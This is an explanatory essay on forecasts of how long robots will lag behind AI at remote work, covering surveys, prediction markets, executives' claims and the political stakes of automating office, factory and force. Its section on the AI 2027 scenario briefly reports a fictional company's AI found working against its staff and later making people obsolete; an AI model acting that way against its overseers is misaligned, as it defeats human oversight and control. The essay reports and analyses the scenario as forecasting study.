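# How long robots will lag behind AI: forecasts of the gap between cognitive and physical automation, and what its length means for political power

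## What the gap is and how its length is measured

AI is taking over work done at a computer faster than robots are taking over work done by hand. Forecasts of how long robots will lag behind range from about two years to several decades. The length of the lag affects who still has a job, and it matters for political power because rulers have always needed many people to keep their records, make their goods and carry their weapons.

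In late 2026, general-purpose AI models are clearly better at cognitive work than at housework. They write software, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude, has planned a rover's route on Mars, according to *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026). *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a November test in which leading models controlled a simulated humanoid, a robot with a roughly human shape. The best model made no mistakes at playing melodies on a toy piano or adding on an abacus. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. Robots with purpose-built software do better, though not yet well enough to rely on. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoids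 from the company Figure completed 56 percent of their trials in unfamiliar homes.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is the more general observation that tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa.

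Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had something like a billion years to evolve the ability to see and move, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people see and move without noticing the effort, even though these skills are harder than abstract thought.

More recent explanations concern engineering. Office work leaves behind documents and meeting notes that an AI can learn from, whereas recording physical work is expensive, as Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out. Some physical tasks also tolerate little error. Rivière and Denain (2026) observe in *Where Autonomy Works* that a robot crossing a room can safely be 10 centimetres off, but a robot reaching for a glass can't. Roboticists interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) said that videos and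 human demonstrations leave out much of what a robot must know about force, such as how hard to grip. The human hand also has around 17,000 touch sensors, and according to Newman's *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), no robot hand yet matches its combination of flexibility, strength, sensitivity and durability.

If *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* is right, forecasts should rely very little on the paradox. The essay points out that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines (tic-tac-toe) and many are hard for both (predicting stock prices), but AI researchers rarely discuss either kind. When those are left out, the remaining tasks will seem to support the paradox whether or not it is true. The essay also notes that computer vision was a standard example of something machines couldn't do until a breakthrough around 2012.

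This objection seems correct about prediction. "Moravec's paradox" is no reason to expect robots to take thirty years rather than three. The engineering explanations are more useful for prediction, because each identifies an obstacle that people can measure and might remove. Some of these obstacles may already be shrinking. In July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues) found that general-purpose models steering a robot arm directly completed at most 5.5 percent of their tasks. By December, Bhamidipaty and colleagues could cite work in which one such model beat specialised robot models at handling objects, though the tests were different.

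### Where the gap starts and where it ends

The gap is the time between AI being able to do nearly all work that people can do remotely and machines being able to do, at scale, the physical work people do now. AI that has reached the first of these points is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. (Many writers use that term for something grander, or more vaguely. Here it means AI that can do essentially all remote work, and nothing about robots.)

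So the gap has not started yet. One measure of the remaining distance is the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare an AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best model scored 16.1 percent in July 2026, up from 2.5 percent when the test began. That model has since had successors, so the figure is probably out of date.

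Even with good measurements, the start of the gap is a little uncertain. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) projects that, if recent trends continue, models will complete most text-based tasks at a "minimally sufficient" quality 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) warns that test projects are neater and more self-contained than real work, so even high scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs. Measuring by tasks therefore puts the start of the gap earlier than measuring by jobs.

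A prediction about robots alone does not determine the length of the gap, which also depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose machines take over most physical work in 2040. The gap is 12 years if AGI arrives in 2028, but 4 years if it arrives in 2036. Two people with the same view of robots can therefore predict different gaps, and the one who expects slower AI progress will predict the shorter one.

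The end of the gap is harder to define than the start because forecasters use at least three different events to mark it. The earliest is the first robot able to do most manual tasks. A single laboratory prototype would count, even if it cost ten million dollars.

A second candidate is the existence of enough robots to replace most manual workers, which could come much later. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies of it almost at once, but Forethought expects that making millions of humanoids will take years, even after someone develops a perfect one. The definition above is closest to this second candidate because it includes the words "at scale".

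Other forecasters care most about an industry that runs without people, in which machines dig up the materials, make the parts and build the next factory and the next machines. The factories together must be able to copy themselves, but no single robot has to. This milestone need not come last, because such an industry has no use for robots that can bathe a patient or cut hair. Forethought also thinks that early robots may specialise in making more robots, because that work will be so valuable. Industry could then run without people while most nurses and hairdressers still had jobs.

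Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) shows how much the choice of mark matters, because its findings support both ends of the range. It found that robots can already do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings such as a space laid out for the robot. That meets a lenient version of the first mark. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and the paper calculates that this share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent if prices keep falling as they have.

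The 40 years depend heavily on that last condition. Robot prices have been falling by about 3 percent a year, reports the Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. Over 40 years, a fall of 3 percent a year adds up to about 70 percent:

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70

If prices fell by 10 percent a year instead, the same 70 percent drop would take under 12 years. So a reader can accept every measurement in the study and still reject its date, for instance because AGI might design much cheaper robots.

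Where robots have to work makes a similar difference. Candelon and Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, expect robots to handle objects on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and give general help at home within 10 to 15. (Asséo invests in robotics and helps sell it in Europe, so he has some reason to be optimistic.) Two forecasters who both accept these estimates could still give answers more than a decade apart, because one is thinking of manufacturing and says three years, while the other is thinking of cooks and cleaners and says 15.

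### Capability, production and deployment

Whichever event marks the end of the gap, the gap can be divided into three parts by how the time is spent. The capability lag is the time engineers spend working out how to build and control robots that can do the work. The production lag is the time companies spend building factories, parts and enough robots once a working design exists. The deployment lag is the time they spend making robots reliable, safe, legal and cheap enough for ordinary workplaces.

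The deployment lag is the easiest to underestimate. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) calculates that a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day. To make only one mistake a day, it would need to act as intended 99.99 percent of the time. Some faults also appear only after long use, so a ten-minute demonstration would not reveal them. Humanoids made by Agility Robotics began falling over when they crouched because a circuit board in the leg had bent slightly over thousands of steps until a cable came loose, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

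It is tempting to estimate each lag and add up the results. Here is an invented example of why that goes wrong. Say the capability lag is 3 years, the production lag 4 and the deployment lag 5. If each waits for the one before, the gap is 12 years. But suppose that companies start on their factories a year before the design is finished, and that customers start trying out robots as soon as there is a design that works:

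| Lag | Length | One after another | With overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 years | years 0 to 3 | years 0 to 3 |
| Production | 4 years | years 3 to 7 | years 2 to 6 |
| Deployment | 5 years | years 7 to 12 | years 3 to 8 |
| **Whole gap** | | **12 years** | **8 years** |

Overlapping the three lags shortens the gap by a third, to 8 years, without making any of the work faster. It also gives production two years to spare. If starting early turned out to be a mistake and the factories needed two years of refitting, the gap would still be 8 years, because deployment would not finish before then anyway. If all three lags ran in parallel from the first day, the gap would be 5 years, the length of the longest lag.

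This kind of overlap is already happening. *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoids a year. A line's design capacity is far from its actual output, but Tesla is evidently not waiting for robots that can do housework. Tasks are also at different stages. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain rated cooking a simple meal as early research and folding basic laundry as something robots could do in the laboratory, while robots that pick items in warehouses were already worth their cost.

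The lags also affect each other. Robots at work produce data that engineers can use to train better ones, and large factories make robots cheaper, which reduces one of the obstacles to deployment. Robotics companies will also do some of the work before AGI arrives. If all the work in the overlapping example began two years before AGI, only 6 of the 8 years would fall inside the gap. A forecast of the gap can therefore depend as much on how much progress the forecaster expects before AGI as on how fast they expect it to be afterwards.

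### Office, factory and force

The gap so far has covered manual work in general, but for politics it makes sense to divide the work that rulers depend on into *office* (administration, such as assessing taxes, keeping records and drawing up plans), *factory* (physical production) and *force* (policing and war). Office work is automated first almost by definition, since so much of it is remote work. Factory and force could follow in either order, because robots are generally better at moving around than at handling objects, and an armed drone doesn't need much dexterity.

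The order of automation could matter to citizens because they have leverage when rulers and employers need their work or obedience and they can withhold it. Tax clerks lose most of their leverage once AI can do their jobs, since a strike would barely inconvenience anyone. Factory workers could still stop production, and the government would have to offer them something or send in police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse. If machines replace the police and soldiers next, nobody is left to refuse, and the government can coerce the factory workers it still needs. If machines replace the factory workers first, police and soldiers keep their leverage after everyone else has lost theirs, which may or may not benefit everyone else.

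Any of this takes time, so the length of the gap matters as well as the order. A short gap lasts under 5 years, a middle gap 5 to 15 years, and a long gap over 15. These boundaries are approximate, but they roughly match political timescales. A short gap could begin and end within a single term of government. A middle gap would span several elections, and a long one would last long enough for a new generation to grow up and enter the workforce.

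Both versions of the invented example, at 12 and 8 years, are middle gaps. Real forecasts are harder to place because most count from today, not from AGI. If we assume, purely for illustration, that AGI arrives in late 2029, then by Candelon and Asséo's estimates general-purpose help at home would follow 7 to 12 years later, a middle gap. Robots that can handle objects on an assembly line would arrive by the same date as AGI, so there would be no gap for that kind of work.

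## What surveys and public predictions say

The best-known surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task, or all office work, or build a house, but none asks how long robots will lag behind AGI. Anyone who wants the length of the gap therefore has to subtract one date from another. This works only if the same people gave both dates and the dates mark the two ends of the gap, which is rarely the case.

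### The AI Impacts survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In aggregate, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* by 2116. The 69-year difference could be mistaken for a forecast of an extremely long gap between cognitive and physical automation.

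But both questions cover physical work. A machine that beat people at every task could wire a house and bathe a patient, and since jobs consist of tasks, it could presumably do every job too, so the two dates should be close together. The group's 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same problem, with gaps of 77 and 104 years between the two dates.

Differences in how the survey presented the two questions probably explain most of this. Before respondents reached the question about all occupations, they answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Wording also had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave a date 17 years away when asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance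 of doing every task, but their answers implied 34 years when they were asked for probabilities for fixed years.

Some of the 69-year gap could still be about robots. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought of physical handling when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. If so, they unintentionally gave one date for cognitive work and another for physical work. The jobs they named as the last to be automated don't fit this explanation well, though. People worried about robots' dexterity would have named manual jobs such as plumbing, but the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science, with 77.

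The survey's dates for individual tasks are more useful, because some of the tasks are clearly physical and others clearly aren't. In 2023, researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop worker within ten years and to wire a new house in 17. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and 27 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A proof found with AI settled one of those seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 24 years early, while wiring a house still takes an electrician. At least on these tasks, the researchers seem not to have expected robots to lag behind AI at all, let alone by 69 years.

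### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a definition much closer to AGI. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

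These are dates for the start of the gap. The institute has also asked its panel about robotics, but the June report on these results gives no date for physical work, so it can't be used to calculate when the gap will end. Still, anyone who accepts 2050 for AGI and thinks robots will be doing most manual work by then should expect no gap.

### Metaculus and the robotics questions

In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI opened a series of robotics questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, to accompany Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). The table gives some of the site's forecasts about robots as of 5 December 2026, except for the forecast of when robots will be able to build a computer, which is from June and comes from Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*.

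| Event | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Commercially available robots can build a personal computer unaided | August 2030 | 19 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house unaided | August 2032 | 16 |
| A state or organisation launches a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031 | 80% | 31 |
| A national military deploys 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031 | 50% | 85 |
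| Russia or Ukraine deploys a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031 | 25% | 53 |

Few people made these forecasts, so a few new participants could move the dates a lot. The dates for computers and houses are for the first robots able to do the work, not for when there will be enough robots to replace most builders. The $500 billion question is relevant to the production lag, and the forecast suggests that the lags will overlap, because somebody will probably start spending on factories before robots can build a house. The military forecasts are relevant to force, but 5,000 four-legged robots could be carrying supplies or scouting, and an army that used them for those jobs would still need its soldiers.

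Combining these dates with the panel's would be a mistake. A gap that started in 2050 and ended when robots could build a house in 2032 would last minus 18 years, which shows only that the two groups disagree about how fast technology is moving.

Among the 53 people who had answered a Metaculus question by October 2025, the median date for a reliable, general household robot was August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038. Two months later, users of the prediction market Manifold were slightly more optimistic, giving a 49 percent chance of one before 2030 in *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*. The Metaculus date for a robot that can change a diaper was July 2041, so even people who expect household robots fairly soon may think some care work will take another decade.

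Two much more popular Metaculus questions, each with over 1,800 forecasters, together come closest to forecasting the gap. In October 2026, Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and the first "general" one in November 2030. The "general" system must have general robotic capabilities, according to a copy of the criteria on the Longterm Wiki. The two dates are three years and two months apart, which would be a short gap.

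However, the stronger system must also pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges ask difficult questions to try to expose it as a machine, so part of the three-year gap has nothing to do with robots. "Weakly general" AI also need not be able to do all remote work, so the real gap would start later than September 2027. The later date requires only one working system, not factories or customers. The three years are at best a rough estimate of the capability lag.

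Another forecast on the site is some evidence that its users expect a longer gap. The median forecast from 28 users is that about 40 percent of Americans will have jobs five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60 percent now. If machines had taken over nearly all office and manual work by then, it would be odd for two-thirds of today's employment to survive. However, the forecasts range from 18 to 56 percent, and people might keep jobs because customers prefer human workers.

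### The roboticists' vote

Roboticists are more doubtful, at least about humanoids. In October 2025, a large robotics conference in Hangzhou held a debate titled "Humanoids Will Soon Replace Most Human Workers: True or False?", according to Robohub's *What's coming up at #IROS2025?* (2025). The listed speakers included Xingxing Wang of Unitree, which makes humanoids. About 3,000 people attended, and Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* reports that 80 percent of them voted no before the debate and 90 percent after it.

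The meaning of this vote depends on the date the voters had in mind. The conference programme used only the word "soon", while Nautilus gives the question as whether it would happen by 2050. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and robots in 2034 could vote no to "soon" and still believe in a short gap. A no to 2050 from someone who expects AGI in 2030 would suggest a gap of more than 20 years.

It would only suggest this, because replacing workers is different from being able to do their work. Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who moderated the debate, told Nautilus that Andra Keay of Silicon Valley Robotics won the extra votes by pointing out that unemployment in the United States stayed about the same through the arrival of cars, aeroplanes and computers. That is a reason to expect new jobs even if robots become very capable. The motion also covered only humanoids, so a voter could reject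 it and still expect wheeled robots and mechanical arms to do most physical work.

Goldberg has technical reasons for voting no, including a shortage of data for training robots. He says that robots still can't tie a shoe or chop vegetables, and he expects carpenters, plumbers and electricians to be needed for a very long time. When Nautilus asked him whether roboticists might share a blind spot, he thought not, because they work with robots and know the limitations. That is a good reason to trust them about today's robots but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts, since the AI researchers of 2023 also knew the limitations of their systems and were wrong about mathematics by decades.

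### Executives' predictions

The earliest dates come from people who sell robots or the parts for them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that humanoid robots were "a few-years-away problem", not a five-years-away one, as Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* reports. In August 2026 the head of Neura Robotics, a German company that makes humanoids, predicted that robots would take over every physical task, without exception, within two to five years, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*.

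Elon Musk has predicted 10 billion humanoids by 2040, at a price of around $20,000 each, according to The Digital Speaker's *Humanoids in the Workforce*. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. Starting from roughly that many robots, the total would have to double about 19 times to reach 10 billion:

16,000 × 2¹⁹ ≈ 8.4 billion

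That means doubling every nine months or so for 15 years.

All three men would profit if investors and customers believed them. Nvidia sells chips for robots, and Musk's Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus. Their predictions may still be right, but people with less to gain tend to be more cautious. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in September 2025 that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects two-legged robots to begin doing useful work alongside tradespeople by April 2028, according to *Why People Hate Humanoid Robots*. Even the robot makers' trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, says in *Humanoid Robots* that it is uncertain whether and when people will adopt humanoids on a large scale.

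Employers, who would have to buy the robots, also seem to expect little change this decade. HCAMag's *How close are robots to replacing human workers?* cites a World Economic Forum report, based on a survey of more than 1,000 employers, which forecasts that by 2030 robots and automation will displace 5 million more jobs than they create. That is equal to less than 0.2% of the world's more than 3 billion workers. The forecast is little evidence of what robots will be able to do, but it is a reason to expect a substantial deployment lag if AGI arrives before 2030.

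Most of the executives' deadlines are still ahead. Huang's is March 2030 if "a few years" means less than five, and Neura's falls between August 2028 and August 2031. But Tesla has already missed its target of starting to ship Optimus to customers in 2025, and it was October 2026 before Musk told investors that early production had begun on the company's large new line. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that American consumers would be able to get an Optimus in May 2029. Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* reports that Musk himself has called the robot's hand and forearm "an incredibly difficult engineering challenge".

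One late product is weak evidence of over-optimism, although missed deadlines for driverless cars make it look like part of a pattern. Sceptics have also made mistakes. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reviews a prediction that investment in humanoids would tail off. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The prediction was only about investment, however, and the robots may still disappoint investors.

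### What the errors imply for the gap

Forecasters have a longer record on AI than on robots, and they have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters in a tournament that began in 2022 gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent; AI reached that level in July 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. AI did one or the other within about a year.

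One popular statistic exaggerates the forecasters' failure. The Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI advances in the tournament that later happened, and experts gave 24.6 percent. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would score below 100 percent on this measure, and it leaves out the advances to which forecasters correctly gave low probabilities and which never happened.

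These errors all concern work done at a computer, which is a reason to expect AGI before the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050. If nothing else changes, earlier AGI lengthens the gap.

Even if robots arrive later than makers such as Neura predict, they could still arrive earlier than most forecasters expect, so a delay would not necessarily mean a long gap. Forecasters may be underestimating robots just as they underestimated AI. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave about a 45 percent chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000 would be commercially available before 2030. By July 2026, they put the chance at 74 percent.

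The two dates are also connected, because AGI could do much of the research that robotics needs. If AGI comes ten years early, robots may come early too, but the gap would stay the same length only if they also came ten years early.

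## AI 2027: AI researchers speed up robotics

AGI could speed up robotics because engineers do much of their work at a computer, such as writing control software, running simulations and drawing parts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) relies on this speed-up and forecasts the shortest gap of any detailed forecast. In its scenario, an American company automates AI research in 2027 and has superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task) by the end of that year. The superintelligent AI then designs robots and directs their construction so quickly that people are obsolete by late 2029, which makes the gap about two years.

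Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the team of forecasters behind the scenario. They wrote it one period at a time, asking each time what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. They meant it as a forecast, but thought AI could plausibly improve up to five times slower or faster during 2027 than it does in the story. They were even less sure about what came afterwards.

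### From automated research to a robot economy

The scenario splits into two endings in October 2027, after staff at the fictional company OpenBrain find signs that its best AI is working against them. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using that AI. In the slowdown ending, it shuts the AI down and builds one that people can monitor more easily.

| Date | What happens | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI codes better than the best engineers | Both |
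| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheap AI remote worker and announces AGI | Both |
| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task | Race |
| February 2028 | AI starts designing robots, and OpenBrain starts converting car plants | Slowdown |
| May 2028 | New robots match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement | Slowdown |
| End of 2028 | Factories make a million robots a month | Race |
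| Late 2029 | People realise that they are obsolete | Race |

The scenario's early steps all involve software. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coding AI, which quadruple the speed of its progress on algorithms. By September, a better model makes progress about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI, or roughly a year's progress every week. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI improves inside data centres first, so superintelligence arrives in a world that has otherwise hardly changed. Sceptics instead expect AI to automate the economy gradually, over decades, because factories and regulations hold back each slightly smarter model. In the scenario, superintelligent researchers do most of the work on robots, during the gap between cognitive and physical automation.

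In the slowdown ending, this work begins in February 2028. AI designs the robots so quickly that the delays come from buying equipment, assembling it and moving it around. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts buying car factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate what a tenth of America's car plants could make after conversion:

1,000,000 cars a month × 10% = 100,000 robots a month

This assumes that a robot takes up about as much of a factory's capacity as a car does. The American and Chinese governments also set up special economic zones, where they waive most regulations. Factories there mostly make equipment for more factories. In the race ending, such an economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and it grows faster because it can buy from the human economy.

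In *AI 2027*'s race ending, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In the slowdown ending, people in February 2028 project that production will reach that rate in the middle of the year, but there is no later figure to confirm this. The end of 2028 is therefore the safer date to quote. The slowdown projection counts driverless vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. With a definition that broad, a million a month is less impressive than it sounds, since Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16 million drones in 2025.

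AI 2027 models its robot build-up on the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. In the scenario, the conversion goes about five times faster because a million superintelligences manage it. Alexander argues that Ford's Willow Run plant was making a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it, and that superintelligence could do in one year what officials in the 1940s did in three. He admits that he is sceptical himself, but only because of "vague heuristics".

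People do much of the building. AI watches each factory worker through a camera and explains in real time exactly how to install each piece of equipment. This AI-directed human labour raises demand for manual workers just as office workers are losing their jobs, and in the race ending companies attract manual workers with enormous salaries and shares in the business. For a year or so, factory workers would have more leverage. The Pentagon gets priority for the new robots.

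### Whether the gap is really two years

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander summarizes the scenario as one where AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028 and most of the economy is automated by about 2029. But the scenario's own production figures seem too low to supply the robots this would require.

If factories were making a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and their monthly output doubled over the following year, they would make about 17 million robots in 2029. Even if output doubled every three months, they would make only about 65 million. The world has more than 3 billion workers, so robots could not have replaced manual workers one for one by late 2029. People could be obsolete only in the sense that industry could run without them.

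How long would it take to make a billion robots, as a rough stand-in for enough to do most manual work? If output doubled every year, until late 2034, almost seven years after superintelligence. If it doubled every six months, until the middle of 2032, or four and a half years after. So the scenario implies either a short gap or a middle one, depending on a growth rate that its authors call hard to predict. (Robots that work day and night could each replace more than one person, which would bring both dates forward.)

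In AI 2027, the capability lag is much shorter than the production lag. Robots match human dexterity for most movements in May 2028, three months after AI starts designing them. This is the scenario's most surprising claim about robots, and it depends on how much AI could speed up robotics research.

### How AI could speed up robotics research

AI researchers could start by improving simulators. A robot that learns by trial and error needs many trials, and in a simulator thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything. Transferring the skill to a real robot is difficult, because simulated cloth and friction never behave quite like the real thing. AI researchers could compare simulations with recordings of real robots and correct the differences. They could also vary the simulated friction and weights during training, so that the robot learns to cope with small errors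 in the simulator.

AI could also write the software that trains and controls robots, and it has already done a little of this. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-4 wrote reward functions, the rules used to score how well a robot is doing in training. Its rules worked better than those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. All the tasks were simulated, so the study is evidence that AI can do the part of robotics research that doesn't require a physical robot.

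Better hardware could reduce the dexterity robots need. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that production demands dexterity today because people designed every process around workers with hands. A robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill if engineers attach the drill to its arm. If AI can redesign both the robots and the work, simple motors and joints may be enough for many factory jobs. This would help much less in homes and hospitals, where robots would still have to handle the same objects and patients.

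Finally, AI might learn more from each real trial by choosing the most informative tests and using better learning algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the superintelligences in their scenario to still need real-world experiments, but substantially fewer than human experts would.

AI 2027 also assumes that by 2027 several companies, such as Tesla, have built large fleets of robots that supply training data. This may prove roughly right, despite Tesla's delays. Denain and Rivière estimate that annual production of humanoids is doubling every six months, though they warn that the trend starts from a tiny base. At that pace, production would grow from 16,000 in 2025 to about 250,000 in 2027.

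### The limit set by physical testing

None of this removes the need to build robots and try them out. Here is an invented example. Suppose a robotics programme would take human researchers ten years, of which they would spend five thinking (including writing code and running simulations) and five building and testing. If AI thinks *s* times as fast and needs only a fraction *f* of the building and testing, the programme takes:

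5/*s* + 5*f* years

| Speed of thinking | Building and testing needed | Length of programme |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | All of it | 10 years |
| Twice as fast | All of it | 7.5 years |
| Ten times as fast | All of it | 5.5 years |
| Infinitely fast | All of it | 5 years |
| Infinitely fast | Half of it | 2.5 years |

Increasing AI's thinking speed from ten times human speed to infinity saves only six months. Halving the number of trials then saves two and a half years. Once AI thinks much faster than people, avoiding trials saves far more time than thinking even faster.

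Even if AI did the thinking instantly, it would have to cut the time for building and testing by 95 percent to finish this programme in three months, as in the scenario. The example may overstate how much work is left. If human researchers were only four years from finishing, with the same split between thinking and physical work, the necessary cut would be about 88 percent. That would still be a large reduction to achieve with better simulators.

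Running tests side by side would help, since a thousand robots can try a thousand ways of gripping a wet plate in the time one robot takes to try one. But this wouldn't reveal faults caused by wear, such as the bent circuit board in Agility's humanoids, because a thousand new robots that each walk for an hour are all still nearly new. Engineers could run robots around the clock, which would fit a year of ordinary shifts (about 2,000 hours) into 12 weeks. The test would then take up nearly all of the three months, leaving almost no time to fix any faults it revealed.

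Having to test designs one after another causes a similar delay. If each version of a robot hand takes a month to make and test, and engineers need to see how one version fails before designing the next, ten versions take ten months no matter how many factories they have.

Whether such a short timeline is believable depends mainly on how far thinking can substitute for trials. Three months, or at least a year, will seem believable to someone who thinks a sufficiently intelligent engineer could predict most failures from physics and existing data, but not to someone who thinks most failures come as a surprise. Informed people disagree widely about this and related questions. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI that could run its own factories, mines and robots without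 human help. She thinks it is nearly imminent, and he thinks it might never happen.

### Evidence that AI speeds up research

There is now real evidence for the first half of the AI 2027 argument, that AI speeds up AI research. Until recently, much of the evidence was poor. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that the survey results showed little, because of problems with the sample size and question framing, and because its own earlier research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

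METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, is stronger evidence because METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

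A doubling is close to the scenario, in which OpenBrain's AI doubles the pace of progress on algorithms by about the start of 2027. The two measures differ, but AI research seems to be roughly on the scenario's schedule.

Robotics research may not speed up as much, because its experiments are harder to run and can be harder to score. An AI model can write the code for an experiment on another AI model, run it, read the score and start again, all on a computer. In robotics, somebody has to order the parts, reset the table after each attempt and repair whatever broke. With "well-specified" tasks, it is also easy to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but it is harder to judge whether a robot lifted a frail patient gently enough.

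Even in software, the slow steps limit the gains from speeding up the fast ones. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if Anthropic's engineers can't do without their work other than coding, faster coding can raise their total output only up to a ceiling. If coding took half their time, instant coding would at most double their output. (This is Kwa's own view, and some of his colleagues disagree.) In AI 2027, 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, speed up progress on algorithms only about 50-fold, because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Robotics researchers would have to wait for robots as well.

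If AI doubled the speed of thinking in the ten-year programme and changed nothing else, the programme would still take seven and a half years. METR's finding is therefore a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but it gives less support for expecting a short gap.

### How the authors have changed their forecasts

When AI 2027 was published in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later than the title suggests. Eli Lifland, for example, had a median of 2030 for AI that could code better than the best engineers. In July 2025, the team added a note that changes to their model had moved its median a year and a half later.

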